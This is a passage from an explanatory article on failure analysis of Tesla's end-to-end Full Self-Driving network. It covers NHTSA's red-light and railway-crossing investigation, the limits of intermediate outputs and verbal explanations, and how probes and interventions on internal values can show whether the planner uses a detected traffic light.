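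At least some of the red-light crashes followed a complete stop. A car that never brakes may not have recognised the light, but these cars had responded to something, perhaps the light or a vehicle ahead. The row for "loss" would not distinguish these cases. After such a stop, the distance the car travels also depends on how quickly the driver reacts. If the car moves off at 2 m/s² and the driver brakes at 6 m/s² after 1.5 seconds, it stops after about 3 metres, but if the driver first brakes after 4 seconds, it stops after about 21 metres. NHTSA says it will focus on whether such unexpected manoeuvres prevent the driver from supervising the car.

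Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable. A repeatable failure gives engineers the best chance of finding a triggering condition, because they can return to the intersection and change one circumstance at a time. NHTSA understood that Tesla had acted to fix the problem there but doesn't describe the action. A change that works at one intersection may leave the same weakness elsewhere.

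In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla on 3 December, the count had risen to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. The definition of the alleged defect now included violations at railway crossings and inadequate warnings of what the car was about to do. Telling the driver what comes next amounts to a second function. The regulator asked Tesla for causal factors, "failure mechanism(s)" and "failure mode(s)" as three separate items, much as they are separated in an FMEA.

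Rating the occurrence of these failures is difficult. The number of red lights encountered with FSD engaged would be more informative for this function than the number of miles driven, which NHTSA asked for. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car runs fewer than one red light in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 encounters without a failure. A fleet of 30,000 cars that each encountered ten red lights a day would reach that number in one day. But to count failures automatically, the maker needs a reliable way to recognise red lights, and the single-network design has no output for that function.

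Tesla's own search for incidents was slow for a related reason. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 15 January, keyword searches had returned many items unrelated to traffic violations, and Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. In a memo of 20 March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 17 April to complete its answers on individual crashes. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026) lists no later step in this investigation.

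Other cases belong in different cells of the FMEA table. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two fatal crashes in the US involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. If the system stopped the cars without a reason, the failure mode was commission of "stop". Tesla redacted the reasons, so the causes column can't be filled in from public information. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The regulator opened a file on 9 October 2026 to decide whether to grant the petition, based on one complaint and three videos.

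### Intermediate outputs as a substitute for functions

NHTSA also asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, including the signals the system perceived, what it showed the driver and the path it planned. If the system records these items, analysts could use them to divide the causes column again.

| Signal the system reported | Planned path | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Stop | The car didn't follow its plan |
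| Red | Go | The planning ignored the light or applied it to another lane |
| Green | Go | The system misread the light |
| None | Go | The system missed the light |

The first row is sound because it compares a plan with what the car did. The last two rows are causes only if the planning part of the network uses the reported signal. If the signal comes from a side branch, that branch may output green while the planner responds to something else, such as a neighbouring car that moved off. NHTSA seems aware of this possibility, since it also asked about conflicts between what the system indicates and what it plans to do.

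The regulator has itself explained crashes by failures of detection. In a separate investigation of FSD in fog, glare and dust, NHTSA looked at nine incidents, one of them fatal, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path" in each of the crashes discussed. That finding is reasonable when a camera can't see, because poor images would degrade both the detections and the planned path. It doesn't establish that the car would have braked if FSD had detected and kept track of the vehicle.

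Some evidence suggests that intermediate results help a network drive. UniAD's last stage receives learned information from the earlier stages, and while driving it adjusts the path to avoid areas that another stage has marked as occupied. In this step, the intermediate result clearly affects the path. In *EMMA*, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) at the robotaxi company Waymo found that training one model on planning, object detection and road mapping together improved all three. This shows that the tasks share useful information, but it doesn't show that a given detection influences a given path. EMMA receives a different prompt for each task, so its list of objects and its path can come from separate runs.

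*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu et al., 2024) examines models tested on nuScenes, where the score depends on how closely a planned path matches the one a human drove. Models that received the car's own speed relied mainly on it and made little use of what they perceived. A simple model trained without any labelled objects achieved competitive results. An engineer could therefore confirm that such a model detected every pedestrian and still learn very little about why it chose its path. The driving in nuScenes is fairly simple and the planned paths did not steer a car, so models that have to drive in dense traffic may depend more on perception.

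Explanations in words have the same weakness. The Alpamayo-R1 paper reports that further training raised the consistency between the model's reasoning and its actions by 37 per cent, which implies that the two often disagreed before. Even a consistent explanation can be wrong about the cause. For example, a car may report that it is stopping for a red light when it is actually stopping because the car ahead is.

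### Probing the network

When the network does not output intermediate results, engineers can look for them in its internal values. For example, they can show the network thousands of images of red and green traffic lights, record its internal values and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the colour of the light from those values alone. If the probe is accurate on new images, the values contain information about the colour.

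Suppose a car drives through a red light in 100 staged tests. If the probe's output is "red" in 90 of them, the network had the information but the car drove on anyway, so adding more pictures of red lights to the training data would probably address the wrong problem. If the output is "green" in 90, it seems more likely that the network misclassified the light. Probing could give the causes column a much more specific entry than "the network planned a path through the junction".

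However, finding information in a network with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network may learn to brake when the light is on. A probe might still find the pedestrian in its internal values, since she is in the image, but she wouldn't be the reason the network brakes.

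In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether a language model depends on the grammatical properties that a probe can read from its internal values. They removed a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from those values and measured how much the model's predictions changed. How accurately a probe could read a property didn't predict how much the model depended on it. Driving networks may behave differently, but an engineer has no reason to assume so.

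A similar intervention could show whether the planner uses information about a red light. The engineer leaves the image unchanged and shifts the internal values from the pattern that the probe classifies as green towards the one it classifies as red. If the planned path now ends at the stop line, and a random shift of the same size does not have this effect, the planner uses that information. The random shift is needed for comparison because almost any large disturbance might make the car brake.

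Experiments on the input can also provide evidence. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017) identified the parts of an image that seemed to matter most to NVIDIA's steering network, such as lane markings and the edges of parked cars. When they shifted only those parts sideways, the steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. The network therefore used these features, at least for steering along a road. Deciding whether to enter a junction depends on more of the scene, including which light applies to which lane.

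The result of a successful intervention applies only to the trained network it was tested on. Retraining can move the information to different internal values, so the engineers have to retrain the probe and repeat the intervention before they can list the same cause in the next version's table. An intermediate output has a fixed place and format, but after retraining the team still has to check again whether the planner uses it.
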